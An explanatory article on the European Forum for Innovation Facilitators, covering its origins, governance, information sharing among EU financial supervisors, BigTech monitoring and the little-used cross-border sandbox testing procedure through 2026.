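# The European Forum for Innovation Facilitators

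## Why the forum was created and how it is organised, 2018–2019

The European Forum for Innovation Facilitators (EFIF) is a standing group in which financial supervisors from the European Economic Area (the 27 EU member states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) share what they learn about new technology in finance. Its members come mainly from authorities that run innovation hubs, where firms can ask a supervisor questions, or regulatory sandboxes, where firms can test a product under supervision. Hubs and sandboxes are together called innovation facilitators. The forum issues no licences, makes no binding rules and runs no sandbox of its own. A firm that wants a licence or a test has to apply to a national authority, which makes the decision.

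These national competent authorities (NCAs) do most of the everyday supervision of financial firms in Europe. Some are central banks, others are securities regulators or insurance supervisors, and some countries have a single authority for all sectors. Three EU agencies, the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), work to keep national supervision consistent. The European Banking Authority (EBA) covers banks and payments, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) covers insurers and pension funds, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) covers investment and trading. The three coordinate on cross-sector questions through a Joint Committee. According to the ESAs' *2020 Work Programme of the Joint Committee of the European Supervisory Authorities* (2019), the European Commission and the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the financial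 system as a whole, also take part in the committee. EFIF sits under this committee. New financial products often span several sectors, and a single app may offer payments, insurance and shares.

### Hubs, sandboxes and EU law

Suppose a start-up has built an app that rounds up card payments and invests the difference. The founders do not know whether they need a licence, or which one, so they ask their supervisor's innovation hub. The ESAs' *Update on the functioning of innovation facilitators* (2023) defines a hub as a dedicated point of contact where firms raise questions and seek non-binding guidance. The hub replies that the app probably provides an investment service and points the founders to the relevant rules. The reply helps them plan, but it is not a decision on a licence application.

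Later, the start-up has its licence or a licensed partner and wants to know whether customers understand what they are buying, so it applies to the regulatory sandbox. The firm and the supervisor agree on a testing plan, which might allow 300 customers for six months and cap how much each can invest. A dedicated team at the authority monitors the test and can stop it if the firm departs from the plan. At the end, both sides review the results.

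Supervisors told the ESAs that firms often contact a hub before deciding whether to apply to a sandbox, and that hub staff may help them prepare the application. In Italy, for instance, the Fintech Channel, a general contact point, helps eligible firms apply either to the Milano Hub, which supports projects before they go live, or to the sandbox. The boundary between hubs and sandboxes is loose. According to EFIF's *Summary of the September 2019 meeting* (2019), members agreed that the labels helped in comparing schemes but were otherwise "not terribly useful".

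A sandbox run by a national financial supervisor in the EU mostly does not suspend the usual rules, though the name suggests that it does. Many of the rules on licences, capital and consumer protection come from EU legislation, which a national authority has no general power to waive. It does have some room in how it applies them. The European Commission's *FinTech Action plan* (2018) described this as a margin of discretion, which comes from the principles of proportionality and flexibility within the rules. Where the law in question allows it, a supervisor might accept simpler internal controls from a firm of five people than from a large bank, but it cannot let the small firm take deposits without the authorisation that EU law requires.

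Other countries have gone further. In November 2025 the Australian securities regulator, ASIC, presented its sandbox to the forum. The scheme lets firms test certain services for up to two years under exemptions written into law (EFIF, 2026). In the EU, only EU legislators can grant such exemptions. They granted some in 2022 through the DLT Pilot Regime, which exempts certain trading and settlement systems based on distributed ledgers (shared databases such as blockchains) from parts of securities law.

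The limit has contributed to the closure of two sandboxes. The ESAs reported in 2023 that one authority had permanently suspended its sandbox after two years because of operational and legal barriers, including the lack of a clear basis in EU rules for treating test firms differently. Another country gave up its sandbox and kept only a hub, because the term "sandbox" had led the market to expect more than the scheme offered.

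### From the action plan to the launch

A financial firm authorised under EU law in its home member state can offer its services in all the others, a right known as passporting. For a start-up, the difficulty is getting authorised. In its Action Plan of 8 March 2018, the Commission observed that supervisors could disagree about which EU rules applied to a new business model and how proportionately to apply them. Without coordination, supervisors in Vienna and Lisbon could therefore treat the same product differently.

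By then 13 member states had set up a hub or a sandbox. In the Commission's 2017 public consultation, industry respondents supported sandboxes. Supervisors were divided. Some thought such schemes lay outside their mandate, while those already open to the idea wanted others to follow. The Commission saw only a limited case for broad new legislation, and on facilitators it limited itself to inviting the ESAs to identify best practices by the end of 2018, issue guidelines where appropriate, and help supervisors cooperate and share information about new technologies. It did not propose a forum by name, but it mentioned that an EU-wide framework for experimentation might come later.

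In their joint report (JC 2018 74), published on 7 January 2019, the ESAs compared the national schemes and set out best practices for running them. They had found good progress within countries but, as members recalled at the September 2019 meeting, relatively little communication or cooperation between them, which could keep firms from growing across borders. A company that had explained its product to one supervisor might have to explain it again to the next. The ESAs proposed guidance on cooperation between facilitators and a joint platform to connect them, as summarised in the National Law Review's *Launch of European Joint Platform for EU Sandboxes and Innovation Hubs* (2019).

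The Commission and the ESAs launched EFIF on 2 April 2019 with an inaugural event in Brussels. In the launch announcement, which FF News' *Financial technology* reproduces, Commission Vice-President Valdis Dombrovskis said the EU had 21 innovation hubs and five sandboxes. The figure for hubs is probably too low. According to the press release for the joint report, the EBA's *ESAs publish joint report on regulatory sandboxes and innovation hubs* (2019), 21 EU member states and three other EEA countries had hubs. Some member states had more than one, including France, which had had two since 2016.

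Participants at the Brussels event also chose the forum's first themes, which the ESAs wrote into its work programme for 2019 and 2020:

- artificial intelligence, big data and machine learning
- tokenisation and distributed ledgers
- open banking, in which banks give other firms access to account data through standard software interfaces
- platforms that bundle financial services from several providers

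Launching the forum did not by itself solve the problem. EFIF's *Summary of the December 2019 meeting* (2019) records a complaint from firms that there were few sandboxes and that their entry criteria differed. The firms expected companies to concentrate their testing in a few countries and still struggle when they expanded abroad.

### The terms of reference

The EFIF (2019) terms of reference took effect on 25 May 2019, once the ESAs' Boards of Supervisors had approved them. They list ten tasks, most of which involve exchanging information and views. Members share the outcomes of their sandbox tests and the trends they see in questions to their hubs, and they try to reach common views on new technologies and the products and business models built with them. They promote consistency in how hubs and sandboxes work, while accepting that national markets, powers and resources differ. They also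 encourage contact between supervisors and firms, and bring in authorities from outside finance, such as data protection authorities, when an innovation raises questions for them too.

Members also look for EU legislation that repeatedly obstructs new services, and for risks to consumers, market integrity or financial stability that may call for action. The terms set no procedure for passing these findings to the EU's legislators. In December 2023, the ESAs were still proposing to formalise that process, according to the EBA's *ESAs recommend steps to improve activities of innovation facilitators*.

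The tenth task, organising cross-border or joint tests across existing sandboxes, is the only one that is expressly voluntary. The forum adopted a procedure for these tests in 2021. Authorities may also choose whether to share anonymised information about individual firms. The other nine tasks are hardly more enforceable, because the terms provide for no binding vote and no sanction against an authority that ignores a common view.

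Each hub and each sandbox run by an EU authority has one representative in the forum, as does each of the three ESAs. An authority that runs both a hub and a sandbox can send one person or two. An authority without a facilitator may still appoint a representative. If it prefers not to, it should at least designate a contact person so that it can follow the work and contribute. The Commission is an observer, and the chair must tell it whenever a member reports a new facilitator. Facilitators from outside the EU can attend as guests if invited, case by case.

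The three ESAs take turns chairing the forum. Each year they prepare a work plan in close coordination with the Commission, which goes into the Joint Committee's programme. The forum also prepares a yearly report for the Joint Committee to adopt. The report covers progress on the plan, the main issues from hubs, the innovations being tested in sandboxes and the hardest problems supervisors have met, with statistics where possible. The forum's tasks are reviewed every year, and the Joint Committee must endorse any change to them.

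### Members, chairs and numbers

The participant list in the summary of the forum's February 2025 meeting gives an idea of who belongs to it in practice (EFIF, 2025). It names 73 regular and new participants, whether or not they attended. Of these, 54 come from national bodies in 25 countries, 14 from the ESAs, and five from the European Central Bank, the Commission and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Norway and Iceland are both on the list, although the 2019 terms refer only to authorities within the EU. Italy has seven people from four bodies, and Luxembourg has one. Nobody is listed for Denmark or Latvia, both of which had sandboxes, but ESMA cautioned that it had not been able to confirm every affiliation. Two Bank of England officials came to the meeting as outside speakers.

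Under the forum's terms, the heads of the three ESAs decide the order in which the authorities chair it. In 2019 Piers Haben, an EBA director, opened the September and December meetings at the EBA's offices in Paris. This suggests that the EBA led the forum at the start, though neither meeting summary gives him the title of chair. It is less clear which authority held the chair between 2020 and 2024. Raquel de Julian Artajo, who headed ESMA's digital finance unit, chaired the February 2025 meeting, and ESMA still held the chair that September (EFIF, 2025) and in November. The EBA took over for 2026, according to the summary of the forum's 26th meeting (EFIF, 2026).

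The schemes themselves have multiplied since the launch. In October 2023 the ESAs counted 41 innovation hubs, with at least one in each of the 30 EEA countries, and 14 regulatory sandboxes in 12 countries. Some of the hubs amount to little more than a contact address. Most hubs date from 2016 to 2019, while half of the sandboxes opened in 2020 or 2021, after the forum had begun its work. The list in the EBA's *Cross sectoral work* shows how unevenly the sandboxes cover the financial sector:

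| Country | Operator or name of sandbox | Year | Sectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Austria | Sandbox & Fintech Contact Point | 2020 | All three |
| Denmark | FT Lab | 2018 | All three |
| Estonia | Sandbox | 2023 | All three |
| Greece | Bank of Greece | 2021 | Banking and payments, insurance |
| Hungary | MNB (central bank) | 2018 | All three |
| Italy | Banca d'Italia | 2021 | Banking and payments |
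| Italy | CONSOB (securities regulator) | 2021 | All three |
| Italy | IVASS (insurance supervisor) | 2021 | Insurance |
| Latvia | Bank of Latvia | 2017 | Banking and payments |
| Lithuania | Regulatory Sandbox | 2018 | All three |
| Malta | MFSA (financial regulator) | 2020 | All three |
| Norway | Finanstilsynet (financial regulator) | 2019 | All three |
| Slovakia | Regulačný sandbox | 2022 | All three |
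| Spain | Controlled testing environment | 2020 | All three |

"All three" means banking and payments, insurance, and securities markets. Germany, France and the Netherlands, three of the EU's largest economies, are absent, so start-ups there could contact a hub but had no domestic financial sandbox.

These 2023 figures are still on the EBA's page but are out of date. Ireland is not among the 12 countries, yet at the February 2025 meeting the Central Bank of Ireland described a six-month sandbox programme on combating financial crime. At the same meeting, the Bank of Greece reported that a legal review was still under way for the launch of its sandbox, which the ESAs date to 2021.

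## How supervisors share information, 2019–2026

When a firm asks a national innovation hub a question, the other EFIF members normally see it only as part of a count of questions. For example, a start-up might want to predict whether people can repay a consumer loan. With the applicant's consent, its software collects a year of transactions through the bank's API, and a machine-learning model turns them into a score. The founders ask their national hub whether they need a licence. The ESAs found in their 2023 review of hubs and sandboxes that licensing questions were among the most common between 2018 and 2022. Hubs usually took between a few days and three weeks to answer. One authority set itself targets of 14 days for trivial questions, 28 for difficult ones and 90 for very complex ones.

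Some hubs log each query by topic, technology and type of firm. These records help them answer EFIF's quarterly survey, in which members report the queries and sandbox applications they have received. The ESA chairing the forum presents the results at the next meeting.

Members update each other through a newsletter on changes to national schemes and a round of country reports at each meeting. According to EFIF's *Summary of Conclusions* (2025) for February 2025, Norway's supervisor had admitted five projects on money laundering and fraud to a new sandbox cohort. Hungary's central bank was streamlining its hub, which had recently handled two queries, and Austria's Financial Market Authority offered to work with the bank bilaterally. In February 2026, one authority reported new guidance on how far UCITS, a common type of EU retail investment fund, may gain indirect exposure to crypto-assets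 (EFIF, *Summary of Conclusions*, 2026).

### Sorting a query

The survey totals are useful only if hubs in different countries sort similar queries the same way. EFIF developed a common scheme for doing so in 2023, when the EBA held the chair, according to the ESAs' *Joint Committee – Annual Report 2023* (2024).

*EFIF taxonomy of Financial Innovation* (2024) is a grid with 40 services as rows, grouped by sector, and 15 enabling technologies as columns, lettered A to O. For example, an innovation hub could record a query from a start-up that uses machine learning to assess loan applicants as 22C. Creditworthiness assessment is service 22, under banking and payments, and C is big data and artificial intelligence. Queries that fit nowhere else go into one of five residual categories, four for services and one for technologies. A glossary defines many of the terms, using EU law where possible.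 The taxonomy is not binding.

The start-up also depends on the bank's API, which has its own letter, A, and hubs could defensibly classify the firm in different ways. The taxonomy allows several letters, so one hub might record both A and C. Another might treat the API as supporting infrastructure and record only C. A third might decide that the firm is really engaged in open finance, number 14, or data sharing, number 9.

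At EFIF's November 2025 meeting, ESMA reported a rise in API-related queries. EFIF's *Summary of Conclusions* (2025) records that members discussed how to classify a use case with the taxonomy and how important APIs had become. The rise is hard to interpret because the glossary defines an API as a set of routines, protocols and tools for building software or connecting systems, which covers part of almost any digital financial product. More firms may have been building services on bank data, or more hubs may simply have been classifying queries as API-related. The summary gives no rule for distinguishing between these explanations.

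Members had a similar difficulty in February 2025 with distributed ledgers (F) and tokenisation (M), the representation of an asset as a digital token. A bond issued as a token on a blockchain fits both. The glossary does not always settle such cases. Its entry for insurance pricing describes pricing as a key part of underwriting and mentions that climate change makes some risks harder to insure, but does not define it. Underwriting has a separate number in the cross-sectoral group.

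### What the survey figures can bear

The summaries of four meetings report the survey as follows:

| Meeting | Volume | Prominent subjects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2025 | 297 cases, double the previous quarter | Crypto-asset issuance (22%); AI and APIs among technologies |
| September 2025 | Hub queries up in the second quarter, but 2024 and 2025 below 2023 | Crypto-assets, investment services; distributed ledgers among technologies |
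| November 2025 | Slight increase | Crypto-assets, payments, investment; rise in API queries |
| February 2026 | Broadly unchanged | Distributed ledgers, AI, encryption, Web3 |

Only the first row has a total, 297 cases, of which 22% is about 65. The share of crypto-asset issuance was already falling, and ESMA noted that the fall coincided with the start of MiCA, the EU regulation on crypto-assets. The doubling is consistent with the lower annual figures, since a quarterly figure can double from a low base. The 297 cases also include both hubs and sandboxes, whereas the comparison with 2023 is of hub queries.

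A few hubs can greatly affect the total number of queries. In the ESAs' 2023 review, most hubs received no more than 50 queries a year, a handful received 100 to 500, and one received between 500 and 1,000. At that rate, the busiest hub would contribute 125 to 250 queries a quarter. Changes inside an authority can also affect the number. The Austrian FMA attributed its increase in early 2025 to the transfer of innovation work to a dedicated fintech unit. The Central Bank of Ireland reported that queries to its hub had risen by 50% in a year after it reformed its procedures, and that about half came from established firms.

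At EFIF's September 2025 meeting, several members discussing the decline said that firms now took questions about crypto-assets, distributed ledgers and the AI Act directly to licensing or supervisory teams (*Summary of Conclusions*, 2025). The survey may not count these questions. Insurance has long accounted for little of the figures for a related reason. EIOPA explained that large insurers talk to their own supervisors, while start-ups and established companies often run pilots with reinsurers, the firms that insure insurers, and have less need of a sandbox.

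A drop in queries can be a good sign. The ESAs linked a fall in questions about payment and e-money licences in 2021 and 2022 to better understanding of the rules and to supervisors' published answers. The survey is a reasonable guide to what firms ask hubs about, but a poor measure of how much innovation is taking place.

### Sharing the result of a test

A sandbox test produces more detail than a query, and much of that detail belongs to the firm. In November 2025 the National Bank of Slovakia dealt with this by inviting Crowdberry, a company that had been through the bank's sandbox, to describe the test to the forum.

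Crowdberry runs a platform through which investors buy stakes in small and medium-sized companies in Slovakia and Czechia. It operates under the EU's crowdfunding regulation and holds the investments through special-purpose vehicles, companies set up for that purpose. Investors can find it hard to sell their stakes before a business is sold or listed, so Crowdberry wanted to offer a bulletin board for advertising stakes to other investors. It joined the sandbox because it was unsure how a bulletin board was supposed to work at scale under the regulation.

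The test covered every stage of a trade. Crowdberry and the central bank examined identity and money-laundering checks, data security, consumer protection, the calculation of a reference price, and settlement by delivery versus payment, in which the stake is transferred only if the money is. Investors made real transactions and gave feedback during the test, and the central bank clarified its expectations in several rounds. Crowdberry changed parts of the service and opened a pilot commercial version in mid-2025.

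The other supervisors asked how investor disputes would be handled, how trades worked in practice and whether the company's use of a central securities depository, which keeps the official record of who owns securities, was relevant to the DLT Pilot Regime. They also discussed how closely a supervisor should monitor a test when the law gives little guidance on a new way of trading. A supervisor in another country could reuse these questions if a similar platform applied. The published account does not report the number of trades, any losses or complaints, or a common view on how the regulation should apply to bulletin boards.

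Supervisors also share results through written reports. Most sandbox authorities publish at least a summary, but two told the ESAs in 2023 that they kept results internal, and two others let the firm decide on publication or agreed it with the firm. Even a short report can be useful if it answers a legal question. Banco de España tested a platform that let companies in the same group offset debts across borders and settle the balance in digital tokens. It concluded that the service was a money transfer under Spanish payments law, so the firm would need a licence before launch. Another supervisor could use the report to identify the legal question, but would have to check the conclusion against its own national law.

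### The 2023 review

Members had asked for this kind of detailed exchange two years before the Crowdberry presentation. In the ESAs' review, published on 11 December 2023, members said EFIF had improved knowledge sharing and suggested more in-person meetings, closer discussion of individual cases and more exchange on specific legal problems.

The ESAs based the review on surveys of EFIF members, discussions at the forum's 2023 meetings and bilateral talks with authorities. Replies covered 31 of the 41 hubs and 12 of the 14 sandboxes. Firms did not take part directly, and only half of the authorities with hubs and about a fifth of those with sandboxes collected feedback from users. The ESAs acknowledged that their findings therefore mainly reflected the views of regulators and supervisors.

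Of the authorities with innovation hubs, 45% judged their hub's work positively and 40% very positively. The European Supervisory Authorities advised caution about these self-assessments. Only a fifth of hubs used any performance indicators, and some of those indicators were just counts of events, publications or firms advised. All but one of the surveyed authorities with sandboxes thought the benefits justified the cost, although none had set a specific measure of success.

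Firms seldom used hubs to suggest changes to the law. The ESAs read this as a hint that hubs were working well, but the inference needs caution because their review has no evidence from firms that could rule out other explanations. A start-up might hesitate to complain about the rules to the authority that will decide on its licence, or might take the complaint to a trade association or ministry instead.

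The evidence is firmer where supervisors described how they had used information from firms. Several hubs noticed that more fintech companies were using selfies, videos and scanned documents to identify new customers, and that some of these tools were not secure enough. Some authorities raised this with the companies, while others changed the rules. In Lithuania, a sandbox test of peer-to-peer insurance, in which members pool money to cover one another's losses, led the central bank to issue guidelines with lighter conditions than the usual licence. Such changes were rare, which the ESAs suggested was partly because EU financial law gives national authorities limited discretion. They saw that limit as a reason to use EFIF to raise problems at the European level.

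To address these gaps, the ESAs recommended that national authorities collect feedback from firms, evaluate their schemes continuously, put firms in touch with other relevant authorities such as tax or data protection offices, and bring more problems to the whole forum instead of settling them bilaterally. The ESAs' own tasks were to re-examine the forum's joint testing procedure, which no firm had used, and to create the formal route to EU legislators that the 2019 terms lacked. They also wanted the forum to advise on future EU laws that provide for experiments.

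The ESAs proposed that the Commission conduct a broader review of EU strategy on financial innovation, which could consider the legal status of sandboxes and whether EU law should allow temporary, controlled waivers. They wanted a common approach partly to prevent countries from competing for fintech firms by lowering standards.

### Monitoring BigTechs

For its work on BigTechs, large technology companies that also provide financial services, EFIF needed data that firms do not volunteer to an innovation hub. When a technology group uses a licence from one country to operate in others, known as passporting, the home supervisor that issued the licence may have figures on users and transactions that host supervisors lack.

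The ESAs called for closer monitoring in advice to the Commission in 2022. A first stocktake through EFIF in 2023 led to a joint report, which recommended regularly compiling a matrix of data on the groups and their services. For the next round, in February 2025, the EBA asked national authorities for data beyond what firms already reported under EU banking and payments rules. It requested transaction figures where available and details of partnerships, including white labelling, in which a financial institution supplies a product that customers see only under another company's brand.

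Members immediately pointed out that access to data was limited. One authority asked that home supervisors share their user and volume figures with host supervisors. Members also pointed to the lack of harmonised identifiers, without which authorities may struggle to tell whether companies in different countries belong to the same group.

The results appeared in October 2025 in a factsheet, the ESAs' *2025 Joint ESA stocktaking of BigTechs' direct financial services activities* (2025). It covered 13 groups, among them Alphabet, Amazon, Ant Group, Apple, Booking.com and Vodafone. Eleven had EU subsidiaries carrying out financial services, mostly payments, e-money and the distribution of insurance. There were 20 such subsidiaries:

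- Ten held licences. Four were e-money institutions, three were insurers or insurance intermediaries, two were payment institutions and one was a bank.
- Eleven relied on exclusions in the EU's second Payment Services Directive, which let them provide certain payment services without a licence. An Apple subsidiary also held an insurance licence and so belongs to both groups.

The exclusions cover, for example, store cards that work only with a limited set of retailers and small purchases of digital content charged to a phone bill. Seven of the eleven subsidiaries using these exclusions belonged to Vodafone, so this part of the count reflects telecoms billing more than technology companies moving into banking.

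The ESAs found no new licences and no new types of service since 2023. This is limited evidence of stability because they did not compare the volume or value of transactions. A company could have doubled its payments business under an existing licence without affecting the finding. The count also covered only services that subsidiaries provide directly, which excludes white-label products, and national authorities supplied the data on a best-efforts basis.

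At a workshop in June 2025, participants identified confidentiality and cooperation with regulators outside finance as further obstacles. The forum responded by setting up a workstream for 2026, guided by the EBA's proposal to identify what data supervisors need and find ways to share it across borders and sectors. The workstream is also expected to improve the mapping of BigTechs and other mixed-activity groups, which combine financial and non-financial business. In February 2026 members particularly encouraged authorities that had licensed BigTech subsidiaries to join. Those authorities are the most likely to hold the missing figures, but participation is voluntary.

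### The strategy review and the plan for 2026

The ESAs reconsidered the forum's purpose, held a feedback session with members in November 2024 and drew up proposals to bring its activities back into line with its 2019 terms of reference. Presenting this work in September 2025, ESMA judged that EFIF had done well in collecting data, taking stock of national schemes and sharing good practice, but had made more limited progress in removing barriers to cross-border growth and getting supervisors to apply rules in the same way.

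ESMA chaired the forum it was assessing, but its criticism is consistent with the record. Members could learn how Slovakia had handled a bulletin board without agreeing on a common approach to similar cases. ESMA's praise for the data collection needs some qualification because the categories were unclear and the BigTech figures had gaps. In November 2025 the ESAs were still working on how to make better use of the survey.

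The EBA presented the draft plan for 2026 that month, and members supported it. The plan gave priority to BigTech monitoring and embedded finance (the sale of financial services inside other companies' apps and software). The forum would also continue to monitor new technologies, explore new tools for helping innovators, and keep in contact with industry and with supervisors elsewhere. The listed initiatives did not include the formal route to EU legislators that the ESAs had recommended in 2023. Members asked how the ESAs would choose future themes and avoid duplicating other work. Under the proposed process, national authorities suggest themes, and the ESAs check for overlaps and decide whether a small group or the full forum should discuss them. For sensitive cases, the ESAs suggested anonymising the information or asking firms to take part voluntarily.

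Work on embedded finance began in February 2026 with a case from CONSOB, the Italian securities regulator. An e-money institution offered payments in an app that also gave access to investments, credit and crypto-assets from partner companies. CONSOB described how hard it was to decide which rules applied and which company was responsible for following them, and to make sure that customers understood what they were buying. Members then discussed game-like features that may influence customers' decisions. The meeting summary, dated 17 June 2026, records no common position.

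The first annual factsheet, planned for 2026, was also to have embedded finance as its special theme. It would combine survey statistics, trends and the forum's view of coming developments. The public would then get some of the information that, under the 2019 terms, was to go to the Joint Committee in a yearly report. The committee's annual report for 2023 has three paragraphs on EFIF and gives no figures on queries. In August 2026 the EBA's page on the forum included the taxonomy, the terms of reference and the 2023 review, but did not mention a yearly EFIF report or the factsheet.

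## The cross-border testing procedure, 2021–2026

A sandbox test resolves questions only for the supervisor that runs it. Although Crowdberry tested its bulletin board in Slovakia, an Austrian platform that wanted a similar one would have to start from scratch with the Austrian supervisor, which could interpret the EU's crowdfunding regulation differently. Such differences also give companies a reason to start with the most lenient supervisor.

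In its Digital Finance Strategy of 24 September 2020, the European Commission gave the forum until mid-2021 to develop a procedure for tests involving more than one country. EFIF's resulting *Procedural Framework for Innovation Facilitator Cross-Border Testing* (2021) is non-binding guidance that gives authorities across the European Economic Area an orderly way to tell one another about a test. It created no joint sandbox, and each authority keeps its own entry criteria and decides which firms to admit.

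Firms make their requests through the EU Digital Finance Platform, a Commission website also promised in the strategy. According to the ESAs, it opened in April 2022 and also offers a map of European fintech firms and information on national licensing requirements.

### How a request works

A firm can ask to test its product in sandboxes in two or more member states, either at the same time or one after the other. It can also use a single sandbox while authorities from other countries observe. The European Commission's *Cross-border testing* page describes these two options. The 2021 framework includes a third, in which the firm tests in one country and has the findings sent to authorities elsewhere. A firm can choose this option alone or combine it with either of the others.

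The firm first applies to a national sandbox in the usual way, or to two if it wants to test in both. It then fills in a common form on the platform, in addition to these applications. On the form, the firm gives its sector, its technology and any licences it holds worldwide, and states whether it has just applied for a test, is in the middle of one or has successfully completed one. It picks the authorities it wants to involve from the list of participants and chooses whether each will run a test, observe or receive the findings. It also explains why it wants several authorities to take part.

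Under the framework, the platform automatically notifies the authorities the firm has chosen and copies key details into a database that the ESAs monitor. EFIF members should get an anonymised overview every month, even if there have been no requests. An authority that the firm did not choose can ask to observe or to receive the findings, but the firm may refuse.

Each chosen authority considers the request individually. It may check whether the product falls within its remit and is really innovative, whether the firm is ready to deal with several authorities, and whether the form matches the sandbox application. The framework sets no deadline for this review. The request ends unless at least one authority with a suitable sandbox and one other authority agree to go ahead. If a firm wanted two sandboxes and only one is available, the request can continue as an observed test with the firm's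 consent.

The authority running a sandbox sets the test plan, including any limits on customers or money, and evaluates the results. Observers can follow the preparation, the test and the evaluation, but they have no say over admission and may not help design the test. EFIF did envisage a shared online folder where observers could give their views on the plan, which makes commenting hard to distinguish from designing. An observer can play a larger part if the firm needs it to, the observer is willing and the authorities running the test do not object.

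The authority in charge may share its final report with observers, but where national law prevents this, they may receive only general information. Afterwards, the authorities should report the main lessons to EFIF, for example in a short presentation at its next meeting.

### One app in Austria and Spain

Take the start-up whose app rounds up card payments and invests the difference. Suppose it is based in Vienna and also wants customers in Spain. Both countries have a sandbox that covers investment services.

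To test in both Austria and Spain, the start-up applies in Vienna and Madrid and names both authorities on the form. It would like to run the tests in parallel, but the authorities decide the timing. The Austrian supervisor allows 300 customers for six months. The Spanish supervisor allows 150 and wants a financial guarantee to cover possible losses. The start-up must then follow two plans and report to two authorities. In return, it learns how customers in both countries use the app, and both supervisors see the app working.

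The supervisors could still disagree about what they have seen. The Austrian supervisor might decide that the app manages customers' portfolios, while the Spanish one concludes that it only carries out their orders. The start-up would have different duties towards its customers in each case. The framework has no way to settle such a disagreement.

An observed test requires less work. The start-up applies only in Vienna and names the Spanish authority as an observer. Spanish officials can follow the preparation, point out problems early and discuss the results, but they do not supervise a test of their own and do not have to accept the Austrian evaluation. If the Austrian supervisor ends the test early, Spain's involvement ends too.

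After either test, a start-up without a licence still needs one. A good result does not give it the right to operate in Spain, but an Austrian licence would, through passporting, whether or not the Spanish authority knew about the test.

### Why no firm took part

By December 2023, no firm had used the procedure. The ESAs thought that passporting could partly explain the lack of interest. This is plausible for a licensed firm, which can already enter other markets. Inviting a second supervisor to watch a test means extra work and another authority that may find fault with the product.

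However, passporting cannot be the whole explanation. It already existed when most national authorities, the Commission, the ESAs and firms identified the limited national reach of sandboxes as a problem. It also does not help start-ups without a licence, which may have the most to gain from learning early how several supervisors see their product.

Some of these start-ups could not enter a sandbox because, as the ESAs noted, certain schemes admitted only firms that the authority had already licensed. Greece had such a restriction. According to EFIF, the Bank of Greece told members in November 2025 that its first sandbox had focused on firms it had authorised, and that new legislation had opened the scheme to others. Such a rule excludes firms without a passport, even though they need a cross-border test more than the firms it admits.

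Differences between the schemes also make testing harder, especially in two sandboxes. Some sandboxes on the EBA's list have no sector in common, such as the Bank of Latvia's and the one run by Italy's insurance supervisor. In the ESAs' 2023 review, preparing a test took two to four weeks in some sandboxes and more than a year in one. The legal time limits for the test itself ranged from six months to two years. Some sandboxes also accept applications only during set periods. A firm hoping to run two tests in parallel could find that the first had ended before the second began.

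The pool of candidates was also small. A firm must apply to a national sandbox before it can use the common form, and a third of the authorities with sandboxes had seen applications fall between 2018 and 2022. Firms that applied had no central team to guide their requests. Under the framework, the ESAs monitor a database, but national authorities handle the casework, and one of them must also act as the firm's main contact.

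Another scheme provides a partial check on the passporting explanation. The Global Financial Innovation Network (GFIN), an international group of regulators and related bodies, had more than 60 members when its *Cross-Border Testing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2020) described a "global sandbox" where firms could try out a product in several jurisdictions, at once or in turn. In an early pilot, the regulators of Bahrain, Singapore, Jersey and Lithuania were among those interested in ATLANT, a platform for digital securities, according to Finadium's *FCA announces GFIN cross-border testing pilot next steps*.

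For its first full cohort, GFIN had a single application form and a compendium on regulation. Its 2022 report, *The Global Financial Innovation Network Cross-Border Testing Initiative*, lists two projects under the testing phase, Bedrock AI and Business Reporting – Advisory Group. Most GFIN members' countries have no passporting arrangement with one another, so a joint test should have been more attractive among them than within the EU. Two projects are more than EFIF managed but few for a network of that size, so cross-border testing seems to be difficult even where firms cannot rely on a passport.

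The ESAs called for a root-cause analysis, to be carried out with the Commission and EFIF members, without claiming to know which obstacle mattered most. Members had mixed views on what should follow. Those who favoured further support for the procedure suggested publicising its benefits, making firms compete for places and identifying the cases that would gain most. They also wanted the question of staff and money resolved, and a thorough cost-benefit analysis that included how the procedure fitted with other cross-border schemes.

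### The requests of 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, EFIF members discussed a cross-border testing request from a firm that provided an AI governance product. The ESAs revisited the 2021 framework in light of a request from a market participant, presumably the same firm. EFIF's summary does not identify the firm, the countries or the type of test requested.

AI governance software typically helps a company document the AI models it uses and check them for errors or bias. A firm that sells such software to banks may not need a financial licence, and would then have no passport to use. The banks' supervisors could still disagree about whether the software was good enough. The framework is open to technology firms as well as financial institutions, although each national sandbox decides whether to admit them. If passporting does suppress demand for cross-border testing, one would expect a request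 from this sort of firm.

In February 2026, the EBA briefly updated members on the platform's features for cross-border testing and on a recent request received through it (EFIF, 2026). This may have been the November request or a new one. Neither summary mentions an authority agreeing to take part or a test beginning, and no outcome appears to have become public by December 2026. The summaries also contain no results from the root-cause analysis the ESAs had recommended two years earlier.

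### Proposals for an EU scheme

Some proposals for closer coordination are older than the forum. In December 2018, the European Banking Federation called for an EU framework for experimentation. It wanted the EBA to act as a hub, helping authorities exchange information and gathering their legal interpretations of existing rules (EBF, 2018). Firms could then build on tests already carried out elsewhere.

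EFIF has taken on much of the information exchange. A collection of legal interpretations would go further, and might help the Vienna start-up more than having a Spanish observer would, because the start-up could see where Austria and Spain disagreed before it applied. The EBA would need staff to keep the collection current, and national authorities would have to take written positions on products they might barely know. Many products would also need input from EIOPA or ESMA.

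In 2020, the legal scholars Wolf-Georg Ringe and Christopher Ruof proposed a "guided sandbox" that member states would run with endorsement, support and monitoring from EU institutions. National authorities would still handle the cases, but a firm would have some assurance that EU institutions backed its supervisor's approach. Those institutions would need enough staff to follow individual tests.

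In 2023 the ESAs considered a pan-EU regime for cross-border testing, which could help firms that national entry rules kept out. They warned that it would need dedicated resources, a central coordination point and closer cooperation between authorities, and they wanted a detailed cost-benefit analysis first.

The Commission already had one scheme with a central organiser, the European Blockchain Sandbox. It launched the sandbox in February 2023 and had a consortium of lawyers, consultants and blockchain experts run it. Leaders League's *Bird & Bird, OXYGY and the European Commission publish final Best Practice* reports 20 cross-border dialogues a year between 2023 and 2026, in three cohorts, or about 60 in all. The dialogues covered financial regulation and other subjects such as data protection and cybersecurity.

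This record gives some support to the view that EFIF's procedure suffers from a lack of central staff, but the comparison is loose. The blockchain projects came from many industries and the public sector, and the scheme was built around discussing the rules with regulators. Firms have to do less for a discussion than for a live test with customers, and supervisors commit to less.

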